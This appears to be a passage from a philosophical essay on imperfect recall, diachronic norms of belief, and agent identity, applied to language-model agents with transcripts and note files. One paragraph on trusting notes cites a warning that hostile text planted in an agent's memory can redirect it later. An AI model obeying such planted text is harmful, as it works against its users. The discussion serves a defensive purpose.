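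The evidential test has a similar weakness when there is more than one information set. Suppose one copy of a model writes files and another reads them. They get 10 if both use a new format, 1 if both use an old one, and 0 if they differ. If both use the old format, neither copy would gain by switching alone, so the plan passes both tests even though it earns only a tenth as much as the best plan.

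For an agent with perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so, like the problem of grouping histories into a few memory states, it probably has no method that is always fast. Tewolde and colleagues show why by turning a logic puzzle into a problem about forgetting. The puzzle is to satisfy every condition in a list at once, with conditions such as "A is true or B is true or C is false". In the corresponding decision problem, chance picks one condition, and the agent says whether each of its three statements is true when it no longer knows which condition was picked. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the condition. Since it can't fit its answers to the condition, it can be sure of getting 1 only if a single set of answers satisfies the whole list, so finding the best plan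 would solve the puzzle.

The weaker solutions are easier to find. A computer can quickly find a moderately accurate causal equilibrium by repeatedly making small changes to the plan's probabilities that improve the average payoff. Tewolde and colleagues show that evidential equilibria can also be found quickly to moderate accuracy if the number of actions in each information set has a fixed limit. When high accuracy is needed, both problems belong to classes that theorists believe have no fast general method.

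How hard it is to find the best plan also depends on what the agent forgets. Gimbert and colleagues discuss A-loss recall, where the agent loses information only by forgetting which actions it took earlier. It still remembers everything it learned from chance events, and a computer can find its best plan quickly. Gimbert and colleagues extend this result to some problems that have A-loss recall once the actions are reordered. They can also convert any problem without absentmindedness into one with A-loss recall, but the new problem may be exponentially larger.

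### Sixty-one forgetful problems

The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues also tests how well computers find such plans. Its benchmark has 61 problems, with decision trees of up to 23 million points. Twenty are simulation problems like the one above, some with several kinds of test and several rounds of real use. Another 23 involve finding suitable people in a network without keeping sensitive information about the others. For example, a medical system looking for blood donors might have to delete what it learned about anyone it turned down. This is like playing Battleship while remembering hits but forgetting misses, so that the player may fire at the same empty square again. The remaining 18 are random trees, included to check that the other problems weren't unusually favourable.

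The paper compares three approaches. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the best plan and can prove that it has found it. Gradient descent makes small improvements until it reaches a causal equilibrium, and a version called AMSGrad adapts the size of the steps. Regret matching also searches for a causal equilibrium. For each action in each information set, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current plan. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero after every round.

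| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which no other method found a better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| RM+ | 90% | 70% |

Most runs had a limit of four hours. On the largest simulation problem, which has about 4 million points, gradient descent took 45 minutes, AMSGrad 21 and RM+ 7, and all three found equally good plans. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently does better than the usual methods. It clearly did better than plain gradient descent, but AMSGrad converged on more problems, though AMSGrad's results come from the best of 27 settings for each problem and regret matching has no settings to adjust.

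The faster methods often, but not always, found the best plan on problems where Gurobi could confirm it. On one random problem with about 12,000 points, Gurobi needed almost two hours to find a plan worth 1.00. RM+ finished in under a second with a plan worth 0.93, and gradient descent reached 0.97 in about three seconds. The benchmark tests methods for calculating plans, so it doesn't show how a language model would choose in the driver's position.

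### Judging the plan or the choice

For an agent with perfect recall, it makes little difference whether we judge the plan or the single choice, because the best plan at the start is also the best way to continue from any point the agent actually reaches. The driver's case is harder, but there are two reasons to judge her by the plan.

First, judging choices one at a time is too lenient. The agent that always misbehaves passes the causal test and gets 2, though it could get 2.43. Second, the test doesn't tell the driver what to do. At a junction, exiting and continuing are each worth 1.6, so she may do either if she considers only her present choice. If she settles every tie by continuing, she never exits and gets 1. She can see why she should continue with probability 2/3 only by considering all her choices together.

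When the driver reaches an ordinary junction, she should follow her plan, because she planned for this situation and has no further information that would justify a different choice. A critic could say that she has to act now, and that an average over trips she isn't taking shouldn't matter to her. That would be a good objection if she had learned something the plan ignored. If she sees roadworks ahead, for instance, she should work out what to do at a junction with roadworks.

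Judging her by the plan doesn't require her to remember making it, either. If she knows the payoffs and knows that she is absentminded, she can work out 2/3 again at each junction. This fails when several plans are equally good. Two copies of a model that have to save their work under the same file name could use any of a thousand names, and neither can calculate which one the other has picked. They need a shared instruction or a record that both can read.

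The best plan can be so hard to find that it would be unreasonable to call every agent that misses it irrational. Bounded optimality is a fairer standard because it allows for the time planning takes. An agent that finds a plan worth 0.93 in a few seconds may have done well if finding one worth 1 would have taken two hours.

We can still judge a single choice by whether it carries out a sensible plan, but the judgment may be misleading. A driver who exits at the first junction gets nothing, yet under the best plan she does so on a third of trips. Someone who saw only one such trip could not tell whether she was following the best plan or exits there every time.

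## Whether rationality requires keeping one's beliefs over time

An agent that has lost the evidence for a belief has to keep the belief without the evidence or give it up, and philosophers disagree about which is rational. It can't work the belief out again the way the absentminded driver can work out her plan at each junction, using what she still knows about the road and the payoffs.

Some requirements, called synchronic norms, apply to an agent's attitudes at a single time. For example, nobody should be 70 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 70 per cent confident that it won't. Diachronic norms govern how attitudes at different times fit together. The best known is Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence.

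### A rule that makes certainty permanent

Suppose P₀ gives an agent's credences, or degrees of belief, before she learns some fact E, and P₁ gives them afterwards. If she has learned E and nothing more, her new credence in any claim H should be

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E) = P₀(H and E) / P₀(E)

If someone rolls a die and can't see the result, her credence in a six is 1/6. When she learns that the number is even, her credence becomes (1/6) / (1/2), or 1/3.

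If she was already certain of H, she thinks H and E together are exactly as probable as E alone, so the ratio is 1 and she stays certain. The rule also makes her certain of E itself, so she can never unlearn anything by following it. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, gives the example of someone who looks at an accurate clock at 9:00 and becomes certain that it is now 9:00. A minute later, the rule still requires her to be certain that it is 9:00.

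The rule also seems to make forgetting irrational. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden imagines someone who is certain that he had cereal for breakfast. Years later he has forgotten that breakfast but has learned nothing that bears on what he ate. Under the rule he should still be certain that it was cereal, which Hedden calls crazy.

One defence is that the rule covers only learning. Hedden points out that we would then need another rule for forgetting. Another defence, which Meacham discusses, is that the rule describes ideal agents, who never lose evidence. This is a reasonable use for a rule, but such a rule gives no guidance to a system that loses its working text at the end of every session.

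### Two roads to Shangri-La

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a harder case in 2003. The guardians of the city of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to choose a traveller's route there. If the coin lands heads, she goes by the mountains and keeps her memories of the journey. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and as she enters the city the guardians replace her memory of the sea with a memory of the mountains. She knows all this in advance.

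Suppose the coin lands heads. Before the toss, her credence that she will go by the mountains is 1/2. On the path she can see the mountains, so her credence rises to 1. When she enters the city, the guardians do nothing to her and she forgets nothing. But she knows that she would now have the same memories even if she had gone by the sea, and that a fair coin decided which way she went. Most philosophers who discuss the case think her credence should go back to 1/2.

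Conditionalization doesn't permit this. She always knew that she would arrive with memories of mountains, so she learned nothing relevant by arriving, and under the rule she should remain certain.

Although she has forgotten nothing, she has weaker evidence in the city than she had on the path. On the path she could see the mountains, which she couldn't have seen from the sea. In the city she has only a memory of them, which she would have had whichever way she came. Like Sleeping Beauty's case, hers suggests that agents whose access to their own past can fail need more than a rule for learning.

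### Judging each moment by itself

Hedden would give up diachronic norms altogether. On his view, what a time-slice of a person (the person as she is at one moment) ought to believe does not depend directly on what she believed earlier. Her past matters only through its effects on her present state of mind. Her beliefs about her own earlier opinions should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's opinions. If she discovers that she was sure of something ten years ago, she should ask how well informed she was then, as she would with a stranger.

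The claim that rationality does not require keeping one's beliefs over time seems wrong at first. Hedden describes a physicist, Frank, who switches between four interpretations of quantum mechanics from breakfast to teatime without getting new evidence. Frank seems irrational, yet a conference hall of physicists who hold those same views may contain nobody irrational. Hedden explains the difference by saying that the physicists in the hall have different evidence from one another, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same all day.

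The explanation depends on Uniqueness, the principle that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. If the evidence supported several, Frank could switch back and forth among them and be rational at every moment. Critics object that jurors hear the same case and reasonably disagree. Hedden replies that jurors bring different memories and background knowledge, so their total evidence differs. He also offers an alternative that doesn't need Uniqueness, on which it is irrational at any given moment to be disposed to abandon one's credences for others.

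Hedden's main argument comes from puzzles about identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. But if the one in Los Angeles reads a weather report, we know what she should believe about the weather without settling that question, because we know what evidence she has. Conditionalization ties her credences to the original woman's only if they are the same person. People can't be duplicated this way, but an engineer can load one saved session into two copies of a language model. It would be awkward if we had to decide which copy was the original before we could say what either should believe.

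### Discarded evidence and interrupted reasoning

Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, objects that the time-slice view permits people to discard evidence. Suppose a man is convinced that capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that found otherwise, but he unintentionally forgets all about it, and his opinion never changes. Afterwards, his belief fits the evidence he has at each moment, yet losing evidence this way is a standard example of irrationality. His lack of intent is no excuse, since people don't choose their other biases either.

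In another of Carr's examples, an agent's beliefs change often and at random. She says she is from Orlando, a minute later from Paris, and a minute after that from Guelph. Her beliefs are consistent at every moment, but she is clearly doing worse than someone whose beliefs are stable.

Carr accepts that people can't help forgetting, but notes that they also can't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and we still treat doing so as an ideal. Requirements can be ranked, as they are in traffic law. Drivers should avoid speeding tickets, but those who get one should pay it, and those who don't pay should go to the court hearing. Similarly, an agent should be coherent both at each time and over time, but if it can't manage both, it should at least be coherent now. Hedden and Carr can therefore agree that the man who no longer remembers his cereal should lower his confidence, and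 disagree only about whether he has fallen short of an ideal.

The lost study is a stronger objection, but its force seems to come from our suspicion that the man is biased and would have remembered a study that agreed with him. If he forgot studies at random, he would seem merely forgetful. At every moment he has a tendency to forget unwelcome evidence, so a defender of time-slice rationality can criticise that tendency without appealing to a diachronic norm.

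Carr also considers cases where someone loses information to gain more. A coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. You see it land heads, while your colleague finds out which kind of coin it is. A device would let you replace your credences with hers, but you would then forget how the coin landed. If we measure error by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, your expected error is 0.48 if you keep your credences and about 0.28 if you take hers, so the swap looks worthwhile. If you had seen tails, the figures would be about 0.44 and 0.71, and you should keep your own.

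Taking the swap violates Conditionalization because it means giving up a certainty. Carr leaves open whether to reject such swaps as a matter of pure reasoning or to adopt a looser diachronic norm. An AI agent makes a similar trade when it clears one file from a full context window to make room for another, and a norm that always counted this against the agent would be too strict.

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, is willing to grant that an agent's state at each moment settles what it should believe at that moment, but denies that this covers everything we assess. He compares Hedden's argument with Zeno's paradox, in which an arrow never moves because it isn't moving at any single instant. Reasoning, like motion, takes time, so it can have norms that an agent couldn't satisfy or break at any single moment.

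In one of Podgorski's examples, a woman is halfway through drawing a conclusion from some evidence when lightning strikes her, and she forgets the evidence and stops reasoning. Elsewhere, lightning puts another woman into exactly the state that the first would have reached next, and she goes on to the conclusion. The first woman's states followed by the second's match those of one person reasoning well. But nobody has reasoned from the evidence to the conclusion, because the evidence played no part in causing the second woman to reach it.

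Hedden replies that such examples are unconvincing, but allows that there may be norms for reasoning, as long as they derive from norms for single moments. A way of reasoning would then be good if it tended to produce beliefs that fit the evidence. This matches most criticism of reasoning, since we object to wishful thinking largely because it leads people to unsupported beliefs. It suits the lightning case less well, because neither woman reasons badly and the problem is that the evidence and the belief are not causally connected.

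Podgorski also asks what a time-slice's evidence is. If it consists of the agent's beliefs, then Frank's evidence changes whenever he changes his mind, and the time-slice view gives no grounds for criticizing him. If it consists only of present experience, it is too limited to support most of what anyone believes.

### Facts that an agent keeps

Weatherson (2015) argues in *Memory, Belief and Time* that when someone remembers a fact, their evidence is the fact itself, which they have kept since learning it, rather than their present impression of remembering it. For example, he remembers that the Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005, though not how he found out, and he counts the fact that they won as his evidence. Two people whose minds seem exactly alike now can therefore have different evidence, because one is remembering and the other only seems to be.

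Suppose instead that memory supplied only the evidence "I seem to remember this". Weatherson argues that if we also needed a reason to think that memory is reliable, we would face a regress, because anything we know about how reliable memory has been is itself remembered. We could avoid the regress by trusting such impressions whenever we have no reason to doubt them. But then a mathematician who used a remembered theorem in a proof would be reasoning partly from a fact about her own mind, and Weatherson finds it strange that her proof should depend on that.

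On Weatherson's view, a remembered fact stops being evidence once the agent has good reason to distrust her memory. The Shangri-La traveller has such a reason, because she knows that her memory would be false if the coin had landed the other way. In Weatherson's variant of the story, the guardians offer each traveller toast with Vegemite or Marmite, and toss the coin only for those who choose Marmite. Travellers who go by the sea get false memories of the mountains and of having chosen Vegemite. Sati, who has always liked Vegemite, chooses it and goes by the mountains. Joe chooses Marmite, goes by the sea, and ends up with the same apparent memories as Sati. In the city, Sati learns about the whole scheme.

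Weatherson thinks that Sati still knows which way she came and that Joe should not be very confident of what he seems to remember. If evidence consisted only of present appearances, the two would have the same evidence and should be equally confident.

Whether this is convincing may depend on how many travellers choose Marmite. Suppose half do. Of every four travellers, two choose Vegemite, one chooses Marmite and goes by the mountains, and one chooses Marmite and goes by the sea. Three of them arrive remembering Vegemite, and one of those three is wrong, which suggests that Sati's credence should be 2/3. If only one traveller in a hundred chose Marmite, it would be over 99 per cent. Weatherson would reject this calculation because it ignores Sati's knowledge that she likes Vegemite. This objection seems right when false memories are rare, but it is harder to accept when a third of the people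 who remember what she does are mistaken.

### Two repairs

Meacham surveys a family of rules that do not update yesterday's credences at all. Each starts from a fixed function, up, which he calls an ur-prior. It might represent what the agent should believe with no evidence, or her standards for weighing evidence. Her credence in H at any time should then be

cr(H) = up(H | E)

where E is the total evidence she has at that time. Hedden's own replacement for Conditionalization has this form, with the same ur-prior for everyone. As long as evidence only accumulates, an agent who follows such a rule changes her credences just as Conditionalization requires. When she loses evidence, it drops out of E and her credences change accordingly.

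In Shangri-La, the traveller's evidence is the guardians' scheme and her apparent memory of mountains. She was certain to have that memory by either route, so her credence that she came by the mountains should be

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

If the guardians replaced the memories of only one sea traveller in ten, it would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

Such rules also prevent old mistakes from lasting. Someone who misjudged her evidence yesterday may carry the mistake forward if she applies Conditionalization to yesterday's beliefs. With an ur-prior, she instead reassesses all her present evidence from that starting point. But the rule doesn't determine what counts as evidence. If the traveller's evidence still included the fact that she came by the mountains, the same formula would assign that fact a credence of 1.

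In *Quitting Certainties*, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum keeps a link between different times but allows certainties to disappear. The rule compares what an agent is certain of at two times. Call the later certainties that she lacked earlier "gained", and the earlier ones that she lacks later "lost". Then

P_earlier(H | gained) = P_later(H | lost)

If she has lost nothing, this is ordinary Conditionalization. If she has gained nothing, it is Conditionalization in reverse.

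To settle how confident the traveller should be, once in the city, that she came by the mountains, we should compare her time there with the time before the toss. Since then, she has lost no certainties and has gained the certainty that she has arrived with memories of mountains. She was bound to arrive with those memories whichever route she took, so her credence should be what it was before the toss, 1/2. Comparing her time in the city with her time on the path doesn't settle this credence. It implies only that if she supposes she came by the mountains, her other credences should be what they were on the path.

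A language model's fixed weights work somewhat like an agent's ur-prior, and the model's earlier opinions affect its next output only if the text in the context window records them. The likeness is only in form, since the model's answers aren't guaranteed to obey the laws of probability. But the text does give the model a large body of present evidence that doesn't change whenever its opinions do. Podgorski thought a human time-slice lacked such evidence.

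### Losing money for certain

The best-known argument for Conditionalization is that anyone who breaks it can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. We can illustrate Hedden's worked example with a barometer. A woman has a credence of 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight, and 0.75 that it will rain if the barometer falls. But if the barometer does fall, her credence in rain will be only 0.65. A dealer who knows this offers her two bets in the evening, and a third in the morning if the barometer has fallen. Her winnings and losses in dollars are as follows.

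| | Barometer doesn't fall | It falls and it rains | It falls and it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 0 | +25 | −75 |
| Bet 2 | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Bet 3 | No bet | −35 | +65 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each bet is fair by her own credences when the dealer offers it, so she should accept if he adds a cent to each offer. She then loses almost $5 whatever happens. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives the general formula for the loss, which is the amount at stake times her credence that she will get the evidence times the gap between the two credences in rain. Here that is $100 × 0.5 × 0.10 = $5, minus the added cents.

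Hedden compares the woman's evening self and morning self to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each self does what is best by her own credences, but together they do worse than if both had refused. We don't usually call two prisoners irrational because of their joint result. To call the woman irrational, we have to assume that her two selves owe each other more agreement than two strangers do, which is the point in dispute. Briggs accepts that assumption, because inference and planning would be impossible if a person's earlier and later selves agreed no more than strangers do.

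Similar bets seem to support Reflection, the principle that people should adopt now whatever credences they expect to have later, but it has clear counterexamples. Someone who knows she will take a drug that makes people 99 per cent confident they can fly should not start believing it today. Likewise, the traveller on the mountain path should not lower her credence to 1/2 while she is looking at the mountains just because she expects to lower it in the city.

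Briggs therefore distinguishes two faults that such bets can expose. One is incoherence, as when a person believes both that it is raining and that it isn't. The other is self-doubt, as when she suspects, perhaps reasonably, that she holds contradictory beliefs. To tell them apart, Briggs adapts an idea from G. E. Moore and asks whether the problem remains when we suppose the claims rather than believe them. We can coherently suppose that it is raining and that we don't believe it, but not that it is raining and not raining. Briggs concludes that bets against someone who violates Conditionalization expose incoherence, while bets against someone who violates Reflection expose only self-doubt.

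Even if Briggs is right, the argument doesn't show that losing evidence is irrational. The woman with the barometer responds badly to something she learns, whereas the Shangri-La traveller learns nothing. Suppose a dealer sells the traveller a ticket on the mountain path that pays $10 if she went by the mountains. She pays $9.99 because she is certain that she did. In the city, her credence is 1/2 and she would sell the ticket back for $5.01, for a loss of $4.98. But she would have bought that ticket only on the mountain path, so if she found it in her pocket, she could infer her route. The dealer could hide the ticket and make a new trade with her, but then he would be profiting from knowing her route when she doesn't, and anyone can lose money to a better-informed dealer. He could not guarantee a profit if he had to make the same offers to everyone in the city, whichever way they came.

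If there are no diachronic norms, we still need to explain why some changes of mind look foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, compares two game shows. In the first, one box contains a skiing holiday and another a beach holiday. A contestant who slightly prefers the beach puts a $50 voucher in the beach box, then changes his mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second, he puts the voucher in the box that has a 5/6 chance of containing the holiday he prefers. That holiday turns out to be in the other box, so he takes the other box. He loses the voucher both times, but only the first loss looks irrational.

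Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves. The first contestant could have hidden his unstable preferences by taking the beach holiday. In the second show, neither choice could have hidden that the contestant's bet had gone wrong. People care about these stories when they choose, so someone who ignores them fails to pursue a present goal, and we can criticise that without a diachronic norm.

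This may be true of people, but defenders of diachronic norms have a simpler explanation, which is that only the second contestant learned anything new about the holidays on offer. But if Doody is right, an AI agent with no interest in how its story sounds would not be irrational for changing its mind as the first contestant did. Its owner, having lost $50, would still have good reason to want a more consistent agent.

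### A transcript in place of a past

Suppose a language model keeps nothing between sessions except a transcript. Yesterday's transcript contains the output of a failed software test, followed by the model's conclusion that the fault is in the code that reads dates. We could treat the transcript as the model's memory or as testimony, like a report from someone else.

The transcript resembles testimony because it is text from outside the model. An engineer could supply a transcript of another model's work, and the model might use it in the same way. But during yesterday's session the model also relied on its earlier steps as text, which the software supplied before each new output. If reading the transcript this morning means trusting testimony, then so did most of what the model did yesterday. The difference this morning is that other people have had more time to alter the file, which is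 a reason for caution, but the Shangri-La traveller has the same sort of reason to doubt her own memory. So it seems best to treat the transcript as a form of memory that needs some of the checks we apply to testimony.

For Hedden, it makes no difference whether the transcript counts as memory or testimony. The model should believe whatever the text supports, given what it knows about how such transcripts are produced. The distinction matters more for Weatherson, who thinks memory can preserve a fact as evidence but testimony cannot pass one on. If the transcript is memory, the model's evidence is that the test failed, provided that the model knew this yesterday and has no reason to distrust the transcript. If it is testimony, the evidence is only that the transcript contains a report that the test failed. Weatherson also describes memory as keeping the same mental state over time, which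 a model that stops and restarts may not do. In an ordinary case, though, the model should believe the test failed whether the transcript is memory or testimony.

Treating the transcript as testimony creates a risk of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the test output makes it 80 per cent probable that the fault is in the date code, starting from even odds. If the model reads the output and then counts yesterday's conclusion as a second, independent witness who is right 80 per cent of the time, its credence becomes

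0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

But yesterday's conclusion came from the same output, so the credence should stay close to 0.8. Hedden makes the same point about people. If Alice and then Bob tell you the same thing, Bob's word adds little once you learn that he got it from Alice. But if the transcript kept only the conclusion, it would be useful evidence about the output that the model can no longer see.

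The model can also face a version of Shangri-La. Suppose its operators toss a coin to choose between two servers for a job, and if they use the second, they rewrite the transcript to show the first. The model knows about this arrangement and reads that the job ran on the first server. Its credence that the job ran there should be 1/2, even if the transcript was never rewritten. It would be different if the model knew only that someone could have edited the transcript. That is always possible, and it is a poor reason to doubt everything in the transcript unless the model has some sign that such editing has happened or often happens.

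Podgorski's account helps when a session stops in the middle of an argument. If the model later reads the first half of a proof and completes it, the earlier steps have helped to cause the conclusion, so we can assess the whole proof as one piece of reasoning. The causal connection would be just as good if someone else had written the first half, so we could judge the reasoning without deciding whether one agent or two had done it. That question will matter more when a plan made in one session is supposed to bind the next.

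The accounts differ most when the transcript leaves something out. Suppose a second test also failed yesterday, but the software cut that test's output from the transcript to save space. If this is still the same agent, Conditionalization requires it to be certain of a failure that it cannot discover from the text. On Hedden's view, the model does nothing wrong this morning if it has no opinion about the second test. Carr would add that the system has fallen short of an ideal by losing the result. These last two judgments are compatible because Hedden's is about this morning's session, which can respond only to the text it has, while Carr's is about the whole system, which someone could have set to keep the failures. If the result matters, this morning's session should run the second test again.

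## Which system is the agent, and how it keeps to a plan

We have to decide what the agent is before we can say whether it remembers something or keeps to its plans. If a test result disappears overnight, for example, someone judging this morning's session can reach a different verdict from someone judging the whole system.

### Four candidates

With a language model, we could judge the weights, which are the same in every conversation, or a single run, meaning one stretch of processing on one set of chips. We could also judge a conversation, which may take many runs, or the whole system, which includes the model and its instructions, tools and external memory. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) draws similar distinctions, and points out that people who recognise the chatbot Claude by its behaviour may never have considered any of them.

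The choice of which system to call the agent affects what counts as forgetting. Suppose a woman tells her scheduling assistant on Monday that she will be away on the 14th, and it saves a note. On Thursday, in a new conversation, she asks it to arrange a meeting, and it proposes the 14th without opening its notes. If the agent is the whole system, it has forgotten what she said. If the agent exists only within Thursday's conversation, it has forgotten nothing, because nobody mentioned her trip there, although it was careless not to check. The same is true if the agent is the run that handled her request. If the agent is the weights, it has not forgotten either, because the weights finished training months before she planned the trip and never contained any information about it.

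If she had mentioned the trip earlier in the same conversation, and the software had since cut that message to save space, the conversation would have forgotten the trip too. A run that began after the cut would not have forgotten it, because that run never received the message.

Philosophers have mostly approached this choice by asking what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers answers that it is a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory in a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. A model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a server in New York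 may handle one message and a server in Texas the next, while a single chip works on many conversations at once.

A thread is a series of runs, each of which receives the conversation's history from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers describing this link as roughly a "memory" relation. Chalmers compares virtual entities such as threads to an Amazon shopping cart, an example that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* retells. Computers around the world maintain the cart, yet a shopper can put things in it and find them there later, which suggests that a thread may not be too insubstantial to be an agent.

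Congdon doubts that threads have much unity. He expects that text would still make sense if a developer switched between two models at every word, so coherent text doesn't show that a single thing produced it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights last from one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make a persisting individual.

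Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over. Each step also consults the cached results of earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model they describe as at least 20 times smaller than the leading ones, the step after 100 pieces of text draws on

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links to earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers, for each position), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of what they carry resembles an intention. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found that a representation of "rabbit" was already active before the model began the line.

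Suppose a different model takes over after the words "His hunger". It receives the text but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and it may finish the line with "habit" instead. If the same model rereads the text on another server, it rebuilds almost exactly the same internal state, including the plan. Beckmann and Butlin therefore identify the individual with one model as it runs on one conversation, whereas Chalmers's thread can survive a change of model. For judging an agent's plans, how we count individuals matters less than what each change loses. Changing the model can lose a plan that nobody wrote down, and starting a new conversation loses everything that isn't in the notes.

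Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the individual is partly a persona, a stable character with its own values that a model can adopt in many conversations. Some evidence suggests that such characters have an orderly basis inside models. When researchers had one model play 275 roles, just four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in its average internal activity. A persona could explain why an assistant has the same values on Monday and Thursday, but it wouldn't contain the details of a plan, such as the date of a user's trip.

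To find out whether an agent kept on Thursday to a plan it made on Monday, we have to judge the whole system, because nothing else existed on both days and could have had the plan on both. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes such a system as built from a prompt that states what the agent is, its earlier output (often condensed), and records retrieved from a database. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) translates claims about an agent's identity into conditions on these parts. For example, the claim that the agent is called Alice might require the word "Alice" to appear in its prompt. By that method, the claim that it still has Monday's plan would require the plan to be stored and to reach the context window when the agent needs it.

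This choice fits the earlier conclusion about frames of reference, that the agent should include whatever carries information to its next decision. But the choice assumes that a file outside the model can be part of the agent's memory.

### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that something outside a person's head can be part of her mind. They compared two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks there too.

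Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed it too before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions as her stored belief guides hers. In a critical discussion, the philosopher Brie Gertler treats this shared role as the argument's first premise. Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, because it would add a step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does. They think this is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

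Clark and Chalmers don't count every record as part of someone's memory. They count Otto's notebook because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, but they are unsure whether this last condition is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

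An agent's note file can meet the condition of regular use if the software loads it at the start of every session. If the agent opens the file only now and then, as the scheduling assistant does, the file is more like a reference book. Ready access depends on the size of the file and the quality of the search. A page of notes in the context window is at least as easy to reach as most human memories, but the agent may fail to find one note among ten thousand if it doesn't know which words to search for.

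Trust is harder, because an agent that automatically accepts its notes is easy to mislead. Foster warns that hostile text written into an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long afterwards, and says that an agent should weigh its own observations differently from claims by untrusted sources. But an agent that checked every note before relying on it would be treating its notes as someone else's report. People mostly accept their own memories by default and check them when something seems wrong or a mistake would be serious. An agent can do the same with its notes if it knows which ones it wrote, and the argument seems to need no more trust than that.

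Critics object that looking something up is not remembering. Otto has to see the page, whereas the address just comes to Inga. Clark and Chalmers reply that this begs the question by assuming that the notebook is outside the system that remembers. They also mention the robot in *The Terminator*, which recalls information by seeing it displayed in its visual field. The objection is weaker still for a language model, because it receives its notes and the earlier part of its conversation in the same form.

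A better objection is that human beliefs often adjust to one another without deliberate effort. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she will probably also stop expecting to pass her favourite café on the way. Otto can correct the address in his notebook and still have the old bus stop, 53rd Street, on the next page. An agent with a large file has the same problem, since correcting one note leaves the others as they were. The problem is smaller if the file is short enough to load in full, because the agent can then compare the notes. People's beliefs don't always adjust either, so the difference is one of degree.

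The argument also concerns only beliefs, such as Otto's belief about where the museum is. Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend only on what is in the head. If Otto's notebook records that he saw the exhibition on Tuesday, he may believe that he saw it without recollecting anything about it. Similarly, a note file can give an agent beliefs about its past, but the argument gives no reason to think the file also provides episodic memory.

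### What an intention does

An agent could believe that it made a plan on Monday without intending to carry it out. The philosopher Michael Bratman has studied what the intention adds. His *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes plans as settling questions about the future, posing problems of means, and filtering the possible solutions. For example, someone who would like to go to a concert and to the cinema tonight has two desires. Deciding on the concert settles the question, and she now has to get a ticket and can turn down invitations that clash. Plans help agents with limited time and attention, who can't reconsider everything each time they act. Norms also apply to plans, which should be consistent and reasonably stable, and the agent should intend the means they require.

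An agent with stable plans can still change its mind. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) gives the example of a law student who planned to specialise in criminal law but learns something that gives her conclusive reason to switch to tort law. Keeping to the old plan would be stubborn. She can switch and keep her larger plan of earning a law degree, so changing one part of a plan need not disturb the rest.

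A harder case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man in wartime France must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he can't rank the two on a common scale. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so Bratman accepts that the young man governs himself at each moment. But Bratman thinks the young man governs his life over time less fully by switching than he would have by keeping to his first decision.

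Bratman considers basing this on the function of intentions, which is to settle things. He admits that a critic could describe that function more narrowly, as settling things only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour the plan, so he adds a comparison with people who act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and they adjust their plans to fit each other's. Similarly, someone who prepares a strategy for an evening interview intends to carry it out through the intention she will have that evening, and in the evening she intends to follow through on what she prepared. Bratman avoids calling this a bargain, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

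The comparison shows why people might value this kind of unity, but it doesn't prove that anyone who lacks it is irrational. An artificial agent might not value it, but its users would still have good reason to want the agent to have it, since they have to plan around its decisions.

### Filling in a plan

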